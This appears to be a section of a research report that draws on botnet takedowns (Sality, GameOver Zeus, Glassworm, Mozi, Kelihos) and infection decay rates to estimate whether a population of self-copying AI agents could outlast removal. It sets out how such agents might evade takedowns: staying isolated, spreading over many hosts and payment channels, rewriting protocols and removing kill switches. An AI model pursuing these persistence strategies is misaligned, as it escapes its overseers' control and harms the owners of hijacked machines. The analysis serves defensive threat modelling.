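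7. **Computing:** What is the cheapest machine that can run an agent capable of copying itself, and how many such machines does nobody watch closely?
8. **Defender effort:** Did the longest-lived botnets survive because they were hard to remove, or because few people tried? If few people tried, their long lives say little about how a population of AI agents would fare against a determined campaign.

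## Taking down botnets that have no central server

Defenders have cut operators off from several botnets that had no central server, so decentralisation alone doesn't make a network impossible to dismantle. They usually did this by exploiting the way the bots communicated. AI agents might be able to keep operating without communicating at all, which makes it harder to say what these successes mean for dismantling a population of agents.

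### How Sality lasted so long

Sality began as an ordinary virus. Falliere (2011), in *Sality*, dates its first public record to June 2003. Early versions attached themselves to program files, recorded what people typed, collected stored passwords and emailed the results to the attacker through mail servers in Russia.

In 2008 Sality's operator added a peer-to-peer network, which made the botnet much less dependent on particular servers. Kleissner's *Sality* (2015) lists two early test networks that died out, a third network created in 2009 and a fourth created in 2010. The last two were still running in August 2026. Europol estimated that the operator had access to as many as one million infected machines at the botnet's peak, according to CircleID. Investigators linked more than 11 million internet addresses to the botnet over its lifetime. One device can have many addresses over the years,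 though some reports give this figure as a number of devices.

The operator used the network only to install other malware. The operator released either a program or a list of web addresses where bots could download one, and the bots passed it on to one another. The programs sent spam, stole passwords and flooded websites with traffic. From 2018, when a victim copied a cryptocurrency address, the main program replaced it with one of the operator's.

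CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) gives two reasons for Sality's long life. It had no central server, and it kept spreading to new computers through infected program files on shared network folders, removable drives and file-sharing services. The operator therefore didn't have to send deceptive emails or look for new software flaws.

Sality is a better comparison for AI agents than most botnets because its copying rate, b, did not depend on the operator's orders, so cutting off the operator would not bring b close to zero. But each copy could spread only in the ways Sality's author had programmed, while an agent could look for new ways.

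### Testing peer-to-peer botnets in 2012

Outsiders could join Sality's network long before anyone took it over. Symantec's *Sality Botnet* describes how a researcher at the security company worked out the protocol the bots used to communicate, then wrote his own program to join the network and estimate its size.

In a project called P2PWNED, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013, *SoK*) tried to measure and attack all the peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012. They represented each botnet as a directed graph, with an arrow from one machine to another if the first has the second on its peer list, the list of machines it knows how to contact. A botnet is sinkholed when every live bot has an arrow to at least one of the defenders' machines and no arrow to any other bot it could reach.

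The team argued that all such networks share two weaknesses. Bots have to cooperate with other machines, and they cannot securely check who those machines belong to. A reliable identity scheme would need a trusted central authority, which would conflict with the networks' decentralised design.

The team counted the bots with crawlers and sensors. A crawler requests a bot's peer list, contacts the machines on it, requests their lists and so on. A sensor is a fake bot that gets onto peer lists and waits for real bots to contact it. The team put its sensors in place three weeks before comparing the two methods over 24 hours.

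| Network | Addresses found by the crawler | Addresses that contacted the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sality, third network | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| Sality, fourth network | 2,113 | 95,809 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, largest network | 350,436 | 443,039 |

The crawler missed more than 97% of the Sality addresses. Many infected machines were behind firewalls or home routers that blocked incoming connections, and Sality's bots left such machines off their peer lists. Those machines could still make outgoing connections, so the sensor recorded them. The sensor's figures are only approximate counts of machines, because addresses change. Zeus bots had permanent identifiers, and the sensor recorded about 140,000 of these in the same day, well below its count of addresses.

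The team then built prototype sinkholing attacks and tried them on the live botnets. The results varied widely:

- **Kelihos** bots let outsiders replace their whole peer list, which made the botnet relatively easy to sinkhole.
- **ZeroAccess** bots kept the newest 256 entries, so defenders could push out the real ones by sending false entries with recent timestamps.
- **Zeus** bots blocked any address that contacted them too often. They also had backup ways to find their operator.
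- **Sality** bots gave each peer a reputation score. The score rose when the peer answered correctly and fell when it didn't, and bots would not replace a peer with a high score.

The team built good reputations for its sinkholes on Sality by following the protocol exactly. Removing the real peers was harder, because the team's method for spoiling the entries for well-rated peers worked only on bots that accepted incoming connections. The team concluded that Sality's design was "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

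The study also found that every botnet it covered was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks in its model. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived even though it was fairly easy to sinkhole, so a long life did not prove a strong design. Thirteen years later, Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote the study, spoke for CrowdStrike when it announced that it had broken Sality.

### How defenders broke Sality

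The attack took place on 31 August 2026, when more than 15,000 machines were still receiving malware through the network. Some of them were "super peers", which other bots could contact directly and which carried most of the network's messages. Each bot kept a limited list of super peers and checked every 40 minutes whether those peers were still online.

Bots accepted as a peer any machine that they could reach and that answered their greeting correctly. They didn't ask for a password or check a list of approved machines. CrowdStrike used this openness in two steps:

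1. It interfered with the routine checks so that bots discarded the real super peers on their lists.
2. It added its own sinkholes to the emptied lists.

The company attacked the super peers first. It couldn't contact most of the other bots because they were behind firewalls or routers, so it waited until they contacted a sinkhole during their routine checks, then emptied their peer lists. In 2012 the researchers had found no way to remove well-rated peers from these bots' lists. Sality had also shrunk a great deal since then, which probably made the job easier.

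The operator signed instructions with a private key, and the bots checked the signature before obeying, so the defenders could not order the bots to delete Sality. But the defenders could change which machines the bots talked to, and that was enough to stop the operator's instructions from getting through.

Some bots still held lists of web addresses from which they could download new malware, so police in four countries took action against domains linked to Sality at the same time. According to Kapko, Europol traced the police work behind the operation to 2017. That is nine years of intermittent work, whereas a growing agent population might double in weeks or months.

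CrowdStrike warned that malware already installed on infected machines was still active, so the program that replaced cryptocurrency addresses could presumably keep redirecting payments. Infected files could also still spread Sality to new computers, since this had never required the operator.

Martin reports that police announced no arrests and that it was unclear whether the operator would try to rebuild. CrowdStrike was confident that the operator could not recover the old network. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026) is more cautious, noting that criminals have rebuilt botnets before and that the disconnected computers still had whatever weakness let Sality in.

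### Why the operator could not repair the protocol

A botnet operator can normally send out an update when defenders find a weakness, but CrowdStrike explains that Sality's way of spreading ruled this out. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same program files, splitting the network into two smaller ones. The bots therefore behaved in 2026 much as they had 20 years earlier, and any flaw in the protocol was permanent.

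Sality's history supports this explanation. Rossow and colleagues say that the fourth network corrected a critical flaw in how bots in the third network downloaded files. But the third network kept running, and the two could not communicate. In November 2012, about two years after the fourth network appeared, the sensor saw only about a tenth as many addresses on it as on the third. The operator had fixed the flaw in new infections but left most of the botnet exposed.

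Sality's defeat is limited evidence about other botnets because its design was old, its owner couldn't change it, and defenders had many years to study it. The operators of Zeus, by contrast, could send new versions of the program through its peer-to-peer network. Kelihos came back in a sturdier form after several takeovers, according to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*.

### Botnets with backup channels

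GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, appeared in 2011. Criminals used it mainly to steal banking passwords. The peer-to-peer design seems to have been a response to defenders' regular attacks on earlier versions that relied on central servers.

Its peer-to-peer network had two backups. A bot that could not get an update for seven days tried a set of addresses stored in the program. If that failed, it used a formula that generated 1,000 domain names a week and tried to reach its operator through them. Defenders who attacked only the peer lists would therefore have had about a week before the bots began trying the backups. Rossow and colleagues had warned in 2013 that a lasting takedown would require both attacking the peer-to-peer network and getting help from several domain registries.

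The US Department of Justice and its partners took down the GameOver Zeus botnet on 30 May 2014. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes the three parts of the operation. Defenders worked out the formula the bots used to generate domain names and took control of the domains it would produce. They spread a false peer list from bot to bot, which locked the machines into a sinkhole. They also took the operator's servers offline so that he could not fight back during the first few hours.

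According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014), all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the defenders' server by July, but the number of infections had fallen by only 31%. CRN's *DOJ* gives the counts as 200,407 in early June and 137,863 on 7 July.

The operators did not recover that network and had to start infecting machines again. On 10 July, a new version of the malware began to spread through spam. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* (2014) reports that this version relied on a new formula that generated 1,000 domain names a day. The company took over one of these names and saw 177 infected machines connect within 12 hours.

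Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers' computers, used public services in place of a peer-to-peer network of its own. Its operators spread it through tampered add-ons for programming tools and through shared code packages. They also used stolen passwords to plant malicious code in more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) lists four channels through which the bots received instructions or learned where to find them:

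- notes attached to transactions on Solana, a public blockchain, where nobody can delete them
- records on the decentralised network that BitTorrent file-sharing programs use
- the titles of events in Google Calendar
- direct connections to servers rented from commercial hosting companies

CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted all four at the same moment on 26 May 2026. If they had left one working, the operators could have used it to direct the bots to new servers and rebuild the rest.

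Backup channels make a takedown harder because defenders have to close every one. If they have an independent 90% chance of closing each channel, they have about a 66% chance of closing all of them when there are four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and about a 35% chance when there are ten.

Glassworm was disrupted even though the blockchain it used is permanent. Its notes on the blockchain directed bots to ordinary rented servers. CrowdStrike does not say in its account how it dealt with the blockchain channel, so it is hard to judge whether the operators could have posted new directions there. It does say that the infected machines now connect to an address it controls.

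Criminals may still be using Glassworm's methods. In October, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported that two malicious add-ons linked to Glassworm belonged to a group with thousands of installations. This does not show that the original operators had rebuilt their botnet.

### Mozi and the value of the operator's key

Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet that infected devices such as routers and cameras through weak or default passwords. The Record reports that it had infected more than 1.5 million devices since 2019. Chinese police arrested its creators in 2021, but the botnet kept running. The security company ESET tracked more than 200,000 Mozi bots in 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*.

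The Mozi botnet's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China a week later. ESET found that someone had sent the bots an update that acted as a kill switch. The update stopped and replaced the original program, shut down some of the device's services, and blocked access to several network ports. The new program could survive a restart, like the old one, but lacked Mozi's ability to communicate.

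The bots accepted the update only because it was signed with the correct private key, so ESET suspected that it came from either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. The update went further than the attack on Sality because it replaced the malware on the devices instead of just isolating them. But a population of AI agents might have no signing key that lets someone replace their software. If a developer had built in this kind of control, agents that could edit their own software might remove it.

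### What isolation would do to AI agents

The Next Web suggests that defenders could use Sality's false-data method against other distributed networks by falsely signalling to their machines that the controller is gone. But an agent that runs its own model doesn't depend on a controller, so even if it were cut off from all the others, it could still look for money, break into a computer and start another copy.

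Isolation would hurt such agents only to the extent that they depended on one another. They might share stolen passwords, lists of vulnerable machines or warnings about defenders. Suppose that isolation removes a fraction s of their copying rate, and that each agent faces the same removal rate as before. The population shrinks only if

b(1 − s) < m, or equivalently s > 1 − m/b.

With b at 0.05 and m at 0.025 per day, isolation would have to cut copying by more than half to shrink the population. A 30% cut would only lengthen the doubling time from about 28 days to about 69, while a 60% cut would give the population a half-life of about 139 days.

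Nobody has measured s for a real population of agents. In the experiment where an agent copied itself through four countries, each copy received a prompt and then worked alone. That suggests s could be small when vulnerable machines are easy to find. It might be much larger on the open internet, where a good list of targets would save each agent a lot of searching.

Isolated agents could also be harder to count. The peer-to-peer communication that helped Sality survive also gives defenders its victims' addresses, because the bots keep contacting the sinkholes. For the same reason, sensors found about 40 times as many Sality addresses as crawlers did in 2012. Agents that never contacted one another would not give defenders a list of addresses, so defenders would have to find each one through its effects, such as unexplained processor use or a complaint from a victim.

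Agents that did choose to cooperate would need a way to recognise one another. Encryption didn't solve this problem for botnets, because researchers could study a captured copy and extract the keys. Anyone who seized a machine running an agent could similarly use its files and passwords to pose as a member of the group. Judging newcomers by their behaviour could also fail. Sality's bots did a simple version of this with reputation scores, and researchers earned good scores by behaving perfectly.

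Isolated agents might be easier to mislead than isolated bots in one respect. Bots in Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in 2007, didn't check who had issued their commands, and researchers showed that anyone could make them run any program. Later operators fixed this by signing their commands. Signed commands would not protect an agent from prompt injection, because it constantly reads unsigned web pages and messages. It is uncertain how well prompt injection would work against a wary agent.

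### Could agents repair a weak protocol?

Sality's operator could not fix the old infections, but agents could rewrite their own communication software. They might notice that their contacts were disappearing, work out why and change how they chose new ones. Human operators had already made some improvements of this kind, such as the Zeus blacklist, which forced researchers to slow down their attacks. But Rossow and colleagues knew of no real botnet that used the tougher peer-to-peer designs academics had published. Past botnets were therefore probably weaker than they could have been, so defenders' success against them may overstate how well the same attacks would work on capable agents.

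Repairs would still be difficult to spread. Agents that adopted a new protocol could no longer communicate with those still using the old one, as happened with Sality's two networks. Supporting both protocols for a while would leave the old weakness open. Agents already isolated could not receive a repair from the others. Thousands of separate repairs would probably split the agents into many small networks.

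A repair could also fix the wrong thing, because if s is small, agents have little need for a network and little reason to defend one. Defenders would then gain more by attacking what each agent needs to run.

### Isolated agents still need money and computing

An agent that runs its own model still has to rent or steal a powerful machine. If it rents, the hosting company can switch the machine off without having to break any peer-to-peer protocol. That would remove the agent as well as isolate it, because it can't make decisions on a machine that is off.

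Cutting off an agent's money would have the same effect more slowly. Suppose agents pay for their machines 30 days at a time, with payment dates spread evenly over the month. If defenders could block every payment, half of the agents on rented machines would stop within 15 days and all of them within 30. The defenders would not need to know how the agents communicated, or whether they did.

But agents could spread their spending over many hosting companies and payment services, which would give defenders a larger version of the problem they had with Glassworm's four channels. Defenders needed only Google's help to deal with the Google Calendar channel, but agents might rent from hundreds of companies in countries that don't cooperate. Blocking payments also wouldn't affect agents running on stolen machines.

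Agents that call a company's model are more exposed to a takedown, because the company's computers are close to being a central server. An agent with a second account at another company could carry on, much as GameOver Zeus could fall back on its generated domain names. Defenders would then have to find both accounts and get the two companies to close them at about the same time.

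## How fast infected populations shrink

Botnets can take years to disappear after defenders cut them off from their operators. The Conficker worm shrank by about 37% a year in a typical country, and Sality probably took about two and a half years to halve. Some infections end within days, especially when an internet provider disconnects the customer. To persist, a population of AI agents would have to copy itself at least as fast as its copies were removed.

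### Counting infected machines

Many estimates of a botnet's size come from sinkhole records. Researchers can also watch a darknet, a block of internet addresses that nobody uses. Bots that search the internet at random for new victims contact these addresses, and researchers can recognise some malware by a mark in its traffic. Both methods count addresses, and that count can differ greatly from the number of infected machines.

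Counting IP addresses overstates the number of infected machines when their addresses change. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) faced this problem with Conficker's sinkhole records in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. A German customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. A thousand infected machines might therefore appear as 7,000 addresses over a week in Germany but only about 1,000 in the Netherlands. The error grows as the counting period gets longer. The sinkhole recorded 120 million addresses in 2013, although the botnet had shrunk to nearly a million machines by the time the study appeared.

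Sality shows the same gap. Over its lifetime it was linked to 11 million addresses, more than 700 for each of the roughly 15,000 machines still connected at the end. Counting each address as a device, as Kapko did, would make the takedown look hundreds of times larger than it was.

Shared addresses can make a botnet look smaller than it is. Some internet providers put many customers behind one address, so a sinkhole may count dozens of bots as one. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their study for this reason. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports that the number of Mozi addresses in Brazil fell suddenly in March 2025. Mozi gives each infection its own identifier, and the number of identifiers per Brazilian address spiked at about the same time. A provider had probably moved customers behind shared addresses, so the drop may have had little to do with cleanup.

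Faults in the sinkhole can also look like cleanup. Conficker's count sometimes fell sharply because the defenders' servers had stopped working, once for several weeks, and later returned to its old level.

Many published infection totals can't be used to measure decline because they add up infections over months or years. According to Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights*, the figure of 700,000 Qakbot infections comes from the criminals' own database and covers July 2019 to August 2023. The database for Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program, listed over 525,000 infections from eight months of 2025. Neither total gives the number of machines infected at any one time. Measuring a half-life requires at least two counts made in comparable ways on known dates.

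### Conficker after the sinkhole

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. By spring 2009 the Conficker working group had cut most of the infected machines off from the worm's authors, who later abandoned it. Conficker is unusually good for measuring cleanup because no operator was resisting it.

Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries. To limit the effect of computers changing IP addresses, they counted the distinct addresses seen each hour and averaged the counts. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but the measured rate of decline is still correct if the share missed stays about the same each year. They divided the counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers and discarded the 10% of weekly values that looked most like sinkhole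 faults.

They then fitted a curve with two parts to each country:

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) before the peak

bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − t_P)) from the peak onwards

In the first part, growth at rate r slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines and the botnet approaches a ceiling K, with t₀ as the midpoint. In the second part, the botnet shrinks by a constant percentage each week from its peak H at time t_P. This two-part curve fitted every country closely. Standard epidemic models usually fitted less well and sometimes gave unstable estimates.

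Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, well over a year after the sinkhole was in place. Like Sality, Conficker spread without needing commands, so cutting off its creators did not stop it from growing.

After the peak, the median decay rate γ was 0.009 per week. At that rate, about 63% of the infected machines remain after a year (e^(−0.009 × 52)), and the half-life is about 77 weeks (ln 2 / 0.009). In countries with slow cleanup, the rate was about 0.005, a half-life of about 2.7 years, while in the fastest countries the botnet more than halved each year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Close to seven years after the worm appeared, DomainTools reported that over 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely trying to contact its creators.

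Governments and industry groups in several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had tried to speed up cleanup through national centres that collected data on infections, passed it to internet providers and helped customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries (p = 0.54). With so few centres, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a large one.

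The centres were right to focus on home internet providers, whose networks held most of the infected machines. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said providers had received the Conficker data, but the providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did warn customers said some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others soon caught the worm again.

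Neglect explains more of the pattern. Infections peaked much higher in countries with less developed technology and more pirated software. These two factors explained 78% of the variation once the researchers allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so the owners of infected computers seem to have been slower than average to replace or upgrade them.

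Other malware also infected these neglected computers. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole, though a day-by-day comparison gave only 6%. Providers that ignored Conficker because it was harmless therefore left customers exposed to more harmful malware.

### Sality's half-life

If a population falls from N₀ to N₁ over a time t, and does so at a steady rate, its half-life is

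T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₀/N₁).

*Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (Sofia Globe, 2026) also gives Europol's estimate that the botnet peaked at up to one million machines, but doesn't date the peak. If the peak came 15 years before the takedown, the fall to 15,000 machines implies a half-life of about 2.5 years (15 × 0.693 / 4.20).

The study of peer-to-peer botnets gives a better estimate because its date is known. On one day in November 2012, its sensors detected just over a million Sality addresses, and about 1.4 addresses for each machine infected with Zeus. If the same ratio applied to Sality, it had infected about 730,000 machines. A fall from 730,000 to 15,000 over 13.8 years again gives a half-life of about 2.5 years.

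The half-life estimate isn't very sensitive to errors in the counts. It is about 2.3 years if every address in 2012 was a separate machine, and about 3 years if defenders saw only half of the remaining machines in 2026. *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the peak at "over" one million where other reports have "up to" one million, but this makes little difference to the estimate. The larger uncertainty is whether Sality declined steadily, which two counts can't show.

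By this estimate, Sality had lost about 98% of its machines before the takedown. It was still infecting new computers, but for most of those years it did so more slowly than people cleaned or replaced the old ones, so it doesn't meet the definition of persistence under active removal, even though it ran for 23 years. If the decline had continued at the same rate, the last 15,000 infections would have taken about 35 years to fall to one. A botnet's long life is weak evidence that its copying kept up with removal, because a large population can take decades to die out.

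Cleanup can be much faster soon after a takedown. GameOver Zeus infections fell 31% in about five weeks in 2014, which implies a half-life of about nine weeks. That rate may not have lasted, since the most attentive owners probably cleaned their machines first.

### An internet provider quarantines its customers

The best evidence on how to speed up cleanup comes from a randomised trial in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019). Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers to study Mirai, malware that infects cameras, routers and storage drives, often through default passwords.

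The provider learned about infections from the Shadowserver Foundation's daily reports. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with newly reported infections to one of three groups. The provider put 40 of them in a "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 approved web domains and saw a page explaining how to clean their devices. It sent another 40 the same advice by email. It did not contact the remaining 43 for two weeks. Quarantined customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but repeated quarantines removed this option.

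The researchers tracked the infections through Shadowserver's reports, a darknet, and decoy devices. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection disappeared within 14 days and did not reappear for another 21 days.

| Group | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine made a clear difference (p = 0.036), though the groups were small. Email made no detectable difference. In interviews, only about half of the emailed customers remembered the message, and a few of the people who had received a warning suspected a scam. These results are discouraging for efforts that rely on notices. Shadowserver Foundation's *Shadowserver 2024* describes helping authorities notify millions of victims a day, but the value of those notices may depend on whether someone who controls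 the connection acts on them.

The high rate in the group that heard nothing is partly due to Mirai usually running only in a device's memory, so switching the device off removes it. About 37% of the infections in that group disappeared from the darknet records within an hour. On the provider's business network, where devices probably stay on longer, the median infection lasted 198 hours.

Restarting a device doesn't fix the weakness that let Mirai in. In the laboratory, the researchers infected seven devices, restarted them and reconnected them. Six caught Mirai again, within an hour on average, and a router did so in under two minutes. But of 97 customers the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five were reinfected in the following five months. Some customers had disconnected devices, changed passwords or reset their routers, but that can't explain why devices also stayed clean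 in the group the provider didn't notify. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

The median also doesn't show how much cleanup slowed over time. In the group that heard nothing, 60% were clean within five days, but only another 14% of the group became clean in the next nine. The half-life rose from less than three days to about two weeks. At the early rate, almost every device would have been clean after two weeks.

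Quarantine takes staff time and annoys customers. About half of the quarantined customers phoned the help desk, and about a third said they had run antivirus software on their computers, which does not clean an infected camera. Of the 97 customers in the earlier group, 18 said the quarantine stopped them from working and five threatened to cancel their contracts. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, a later presentation by Noroozian, also concluded that quarantining works but is costly. Providers have little incentive to bear that cost.

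The provider also couldn't act on infections it didn't know about. On a typical day, Shadowserver's reports listed about a tenth of the infected customers visible from the darknet. So even a provider willing to quarantine every infected customer would have removed many infections late or missed them altogether.

### Botnets that replace their losses

A botnet can keep its size even when individual infections are short. Mohammed and colleagues still found about 12,500 hosts infected with Mozi a day in 2025, although the botnet had seemed to collapse after its 2023 kill switch. They looked for machines that tried to infect their test networks, and they also crawled Mozi's peer-to-peer network. They saw no overall decline over ten months. Earlier studies had found roughly 10,000 to 20,000 infected hosts a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. ESET's figure of more than 200,000 bots in 2023 probably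 isn't a daily count, so it is unclear how much the kill switch reduced the botnet.

The median Mozi infection lasted about 10 hours and the mean about 49. At that mean, Mozi had to make roughly 6,000 new infections a day to keep 12,500 devices infected. Many of these were probably the same devices being reinfected after a restart. Nobody seems to be running the botnet. The researchers found no new versions of the malware or new instructions, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

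Replacing infected devices shrinks such a botnet only if the new ones are safer, and newly connected devices can even make it grow. In September 2025, the number of Mozi sources at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Their attacks mostly used a flaw in old Netgear routers, so the researchers suspect that people had connected outdated devices.

Mozi is the closest of these botnets to a persistent population. It has no active operator and has replaced its losses for at least ten months. But most of those losses probably came from restarts and address changes, with little deliberate effort to remove it, so Mozi is weaker evidence about whether a population could survive active removal.

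Other router malware has lasted too. The FBI and its partners sinkholed VPNFilter in May 2018, and the Shadowserver Foundation was still reporting infections to network owners every day in February 2022.

Some newer botnets run on television boxes. Barracuda's *Top threat trends of the 2025 botnet landscape* (2026) reports that BadBox 2.0 infected more than 10 million connected television devices, either before they were sold or through an update required during setup. Kimwolf infected another 2 million Android devices. These are totals, so they can't be used to calculate a half-life. But resetting a device infected with BadBox 2.0 might reinstall the malware, which suggests that ordinary cleaning would do little to shrink the botnet.

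Botnets can grow far faster than cleanup shrinks them. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals move deeper into networks, hiding in edge infrastructure* reports that the Aisuru botnet tripled in size in one week in September 2025. At Conficker's median rate of decline, a botnet that had tripled would take more than two years to return to its earlier size.

The same article reports that half of the victims of DanaBot, which is banking malware, contacted its servers on only one day in 2025, and that 75% of infections lasted less than three days. Some owners or security programs may have removed it quickly. But the criminals may also have taken what they wanted and abandoned the machines, in which case the short infections are weak evidence of how quickly defenders remove malware.

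### What would remove an AI agent

These rates show how often agents would have to copy themselves to keep their population from shrinking. If a population would otherwise decline with half-life T, each agent has to make one copy every T / ln 2, or about 1.44T, on average. The Mirai rows treat the median length of infection as a half-life.

| Rate of decline | Half-life | Copying needed to stay level |
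|---|---|---|
| Sality, 2012 to 2026 | about 2.5 years | one copy every 3.5 years |
| Conficker, median country | 77 weeks | one copy every 2 years |
| GameOver Zeus, summer 2014 | about 9 weeks | one copy every 3 months |
| Mirai, customer not told | 66 hours | one copy every 4 days |
| Mirai, customer quarantined | 26 hours | one copy every 38 hours |

If each agent copied itself every 20 days, the population would easily outgrow losses at the Sality, Conficker or GameOver Zeus rates, but it would die out at either of the Mirai rates. Sality and Conficker were still infecting machines as they shrank, so people were removing infections somewhat faster than the rates in the table. But the slow rates come from computers whose owners mostly didn't know or care that they were infected. Whether agents would be similarly neglected depends on who or what is removing them.

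**Replacing old devices** would barely reduce the agent population. If owners replaced their machines every four years on average, this would remove about 0.07% of agents a day, while the agent above copies itself at a rate of 5% a day. An agent on a rented server might survive the replacement, because the hosting company can move a customer's files to new hardware.

Restarting machines would be less effective against agents than it is against Mirai. A model's weights are normally stored on disk, so they would survive a restart. Whether the agent started again would depend on how it had set itself up.

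**Patching** closes the way in but leaves an existing agent running, so it lowers the copying rate b more than it raises the removal rate m. It can be slow even when the danger is well known. While attackers were exploiting two flaws in Cisco firewalls, the Shadowserver Foundation (2025) counted about 48,800 unpatched firewalls on 29 September 2025 and about 45,000 on 4 October. If the count had kept falling by the same percentage every five days, about half would still have been open to attack after six weeks.

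Telling the owner would probably work better for servers than for home devices. A company that rents out computers can switch off a suspicious one without waiting for the customer to understand the problem, which goes further than quarantine. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* describes a British-led operation in June 2024 against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals use to control computers they have broken into. Criminals usually run such tools on servers, where a hosting company can act. The operation took down 593 of the 690 copies it targeted, but those 690 were only the copies that investigators had already found.

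**The owner's costs** may be the biggest difference between an agent and a dormant bot, if owners of expensive processors notice strangers using them. How much this helps remove agents depends on how soon the owners notice.

Suppose agents break into cloud accounts whose owners check the bill once a month and shut down anything they don't recognise. Agents that arrived at random times would last 15 days on average. If each agent copied itself every 20 days, it would make an average of 0.75 copies before removal, and the population would shrink. If the owners checked only every two months, each agent would last an average of 30 days and make 1.5 copies, and the population would grow. The removal rate on paid hardware could therefore be much closer to the quarantine rate than to Conficker's, but only if owners check their bills.

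## Why some takedowns are undone within months

Criminals have often rebuilt a botnet or malware business within months of a takedown, and sometimes within days. In most of these cases the operators stayed free and kept their software, so they could rent new servers and infect new machines. A population of AI agents might have no human operators, but any surviving copy with access to computing power could rebuild the population.

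### Kelihos and its operator

The spam botnet Kelihos came back repeatedly until police caught the man who ran it. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies him as Pyotr Levashov, who was also behind two earlier botnets, Storm and Waledac. Kelihos appeared in late 2010, shortly after defenders dismantled Waledac.

Kaspersky and Microsoft took over the first version of Kelihos in September 2011, when it had about 40,000 infected computers. Defenders took over its successor on 21 March 2012, and Stone-Gross counted more than 118,000 machines in it (*Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection*, 2012). The botnet had roughly tripled in six months despite losing its original bots. Its operator didn't need them because he could pay other criminals for each new computer they infected. The 118,000 machines were never all online together,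 and on average about 13,900 were connected to the sinkhole at a time.

CrowdStrike took over another version of Kelihos in February 2013, live at a security conference. A new version appeared that summer and ran for almost four years, with an estimated 50,000 to 75,000 machines. In April 2017, Spanish police arrested its operator, Levashov, and defenders ended the botnet by moving its bots to a sinkhole, which recorded 50,541 infections.

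Defenders used false peer lists to cut off the Kelihos bots in both 2012 and 2017. The main difference was that the operator was in custody in 2017, so the arrest is the most likely reason that Kelihos stayed down. But the arrest might not have been enough without the sinkhole, since a partner could have taken over a working botnet.

### Five more returns

Similar things happened after five of the best-known takedowns since 2020. The infection totals below come from Microsoft and American prosecutors and cover different periods, so they can't be compared.

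| Malware | Takedown | Infections before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | October 2020 | over 1 million since 2016 | still active in November 2021 |
| Emotet | January 2021 | over 1.6 million in under ten months | back in November 2021; about 130,000 by March 2022 |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | over 700,000 in four years | small email campaigns from December 2023 |
| Lumma | May 2025 | about 394,000 in two months | near its earlier level of activity by July 2025 |
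| DanaBot | May 2025 | over 300,000 | new version in November 2025 |

TrickBot gave ransomware gangs a way into company networks. Under an American court order, Microsoft began by disabling 62 of the 69 TrickBot servers it had identified. The operators then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. By 18 October, 120 of the 128 servers were down, but the operators were still free and the computers were still infected.

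That incomplete takedown later allowed criminals to undo a more thorough one. In January 2021, police in several countries seized Emotet, a botnet that other criminals paid to install their malware, and in April they had the infected computers delete it. In November, Emotet's operators, who had no bots of their own left, began using another gang's botnet, TrickBot, to distribute a new version of Emotet. By the following March, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 new Emotet bots.

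Qakbot came back much smaller. The FBI had removed it from infected computers and seized some of the group's money, but nobody was arrested. Less than four months later, Microsoft found a new version in a small batch of emails sent to hotel businesses. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged a Russian man with leading the group and alleged that he kept infecting victims by other methods after the takedown.

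Lumma, which steals passwords, recovered fastest. Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 of its domains in May 2025, and by July the security company Trend Micro saw it attacking almost as many accounts as before. Lumma declined that autumn, after someone published the personal details of its alleged core members and many customers moved to rival products. ReversingLabs' *Infostealers highlight malware-as-a-service trend* describes a newer program, RemusStealer, as a possible variant of Lumma.

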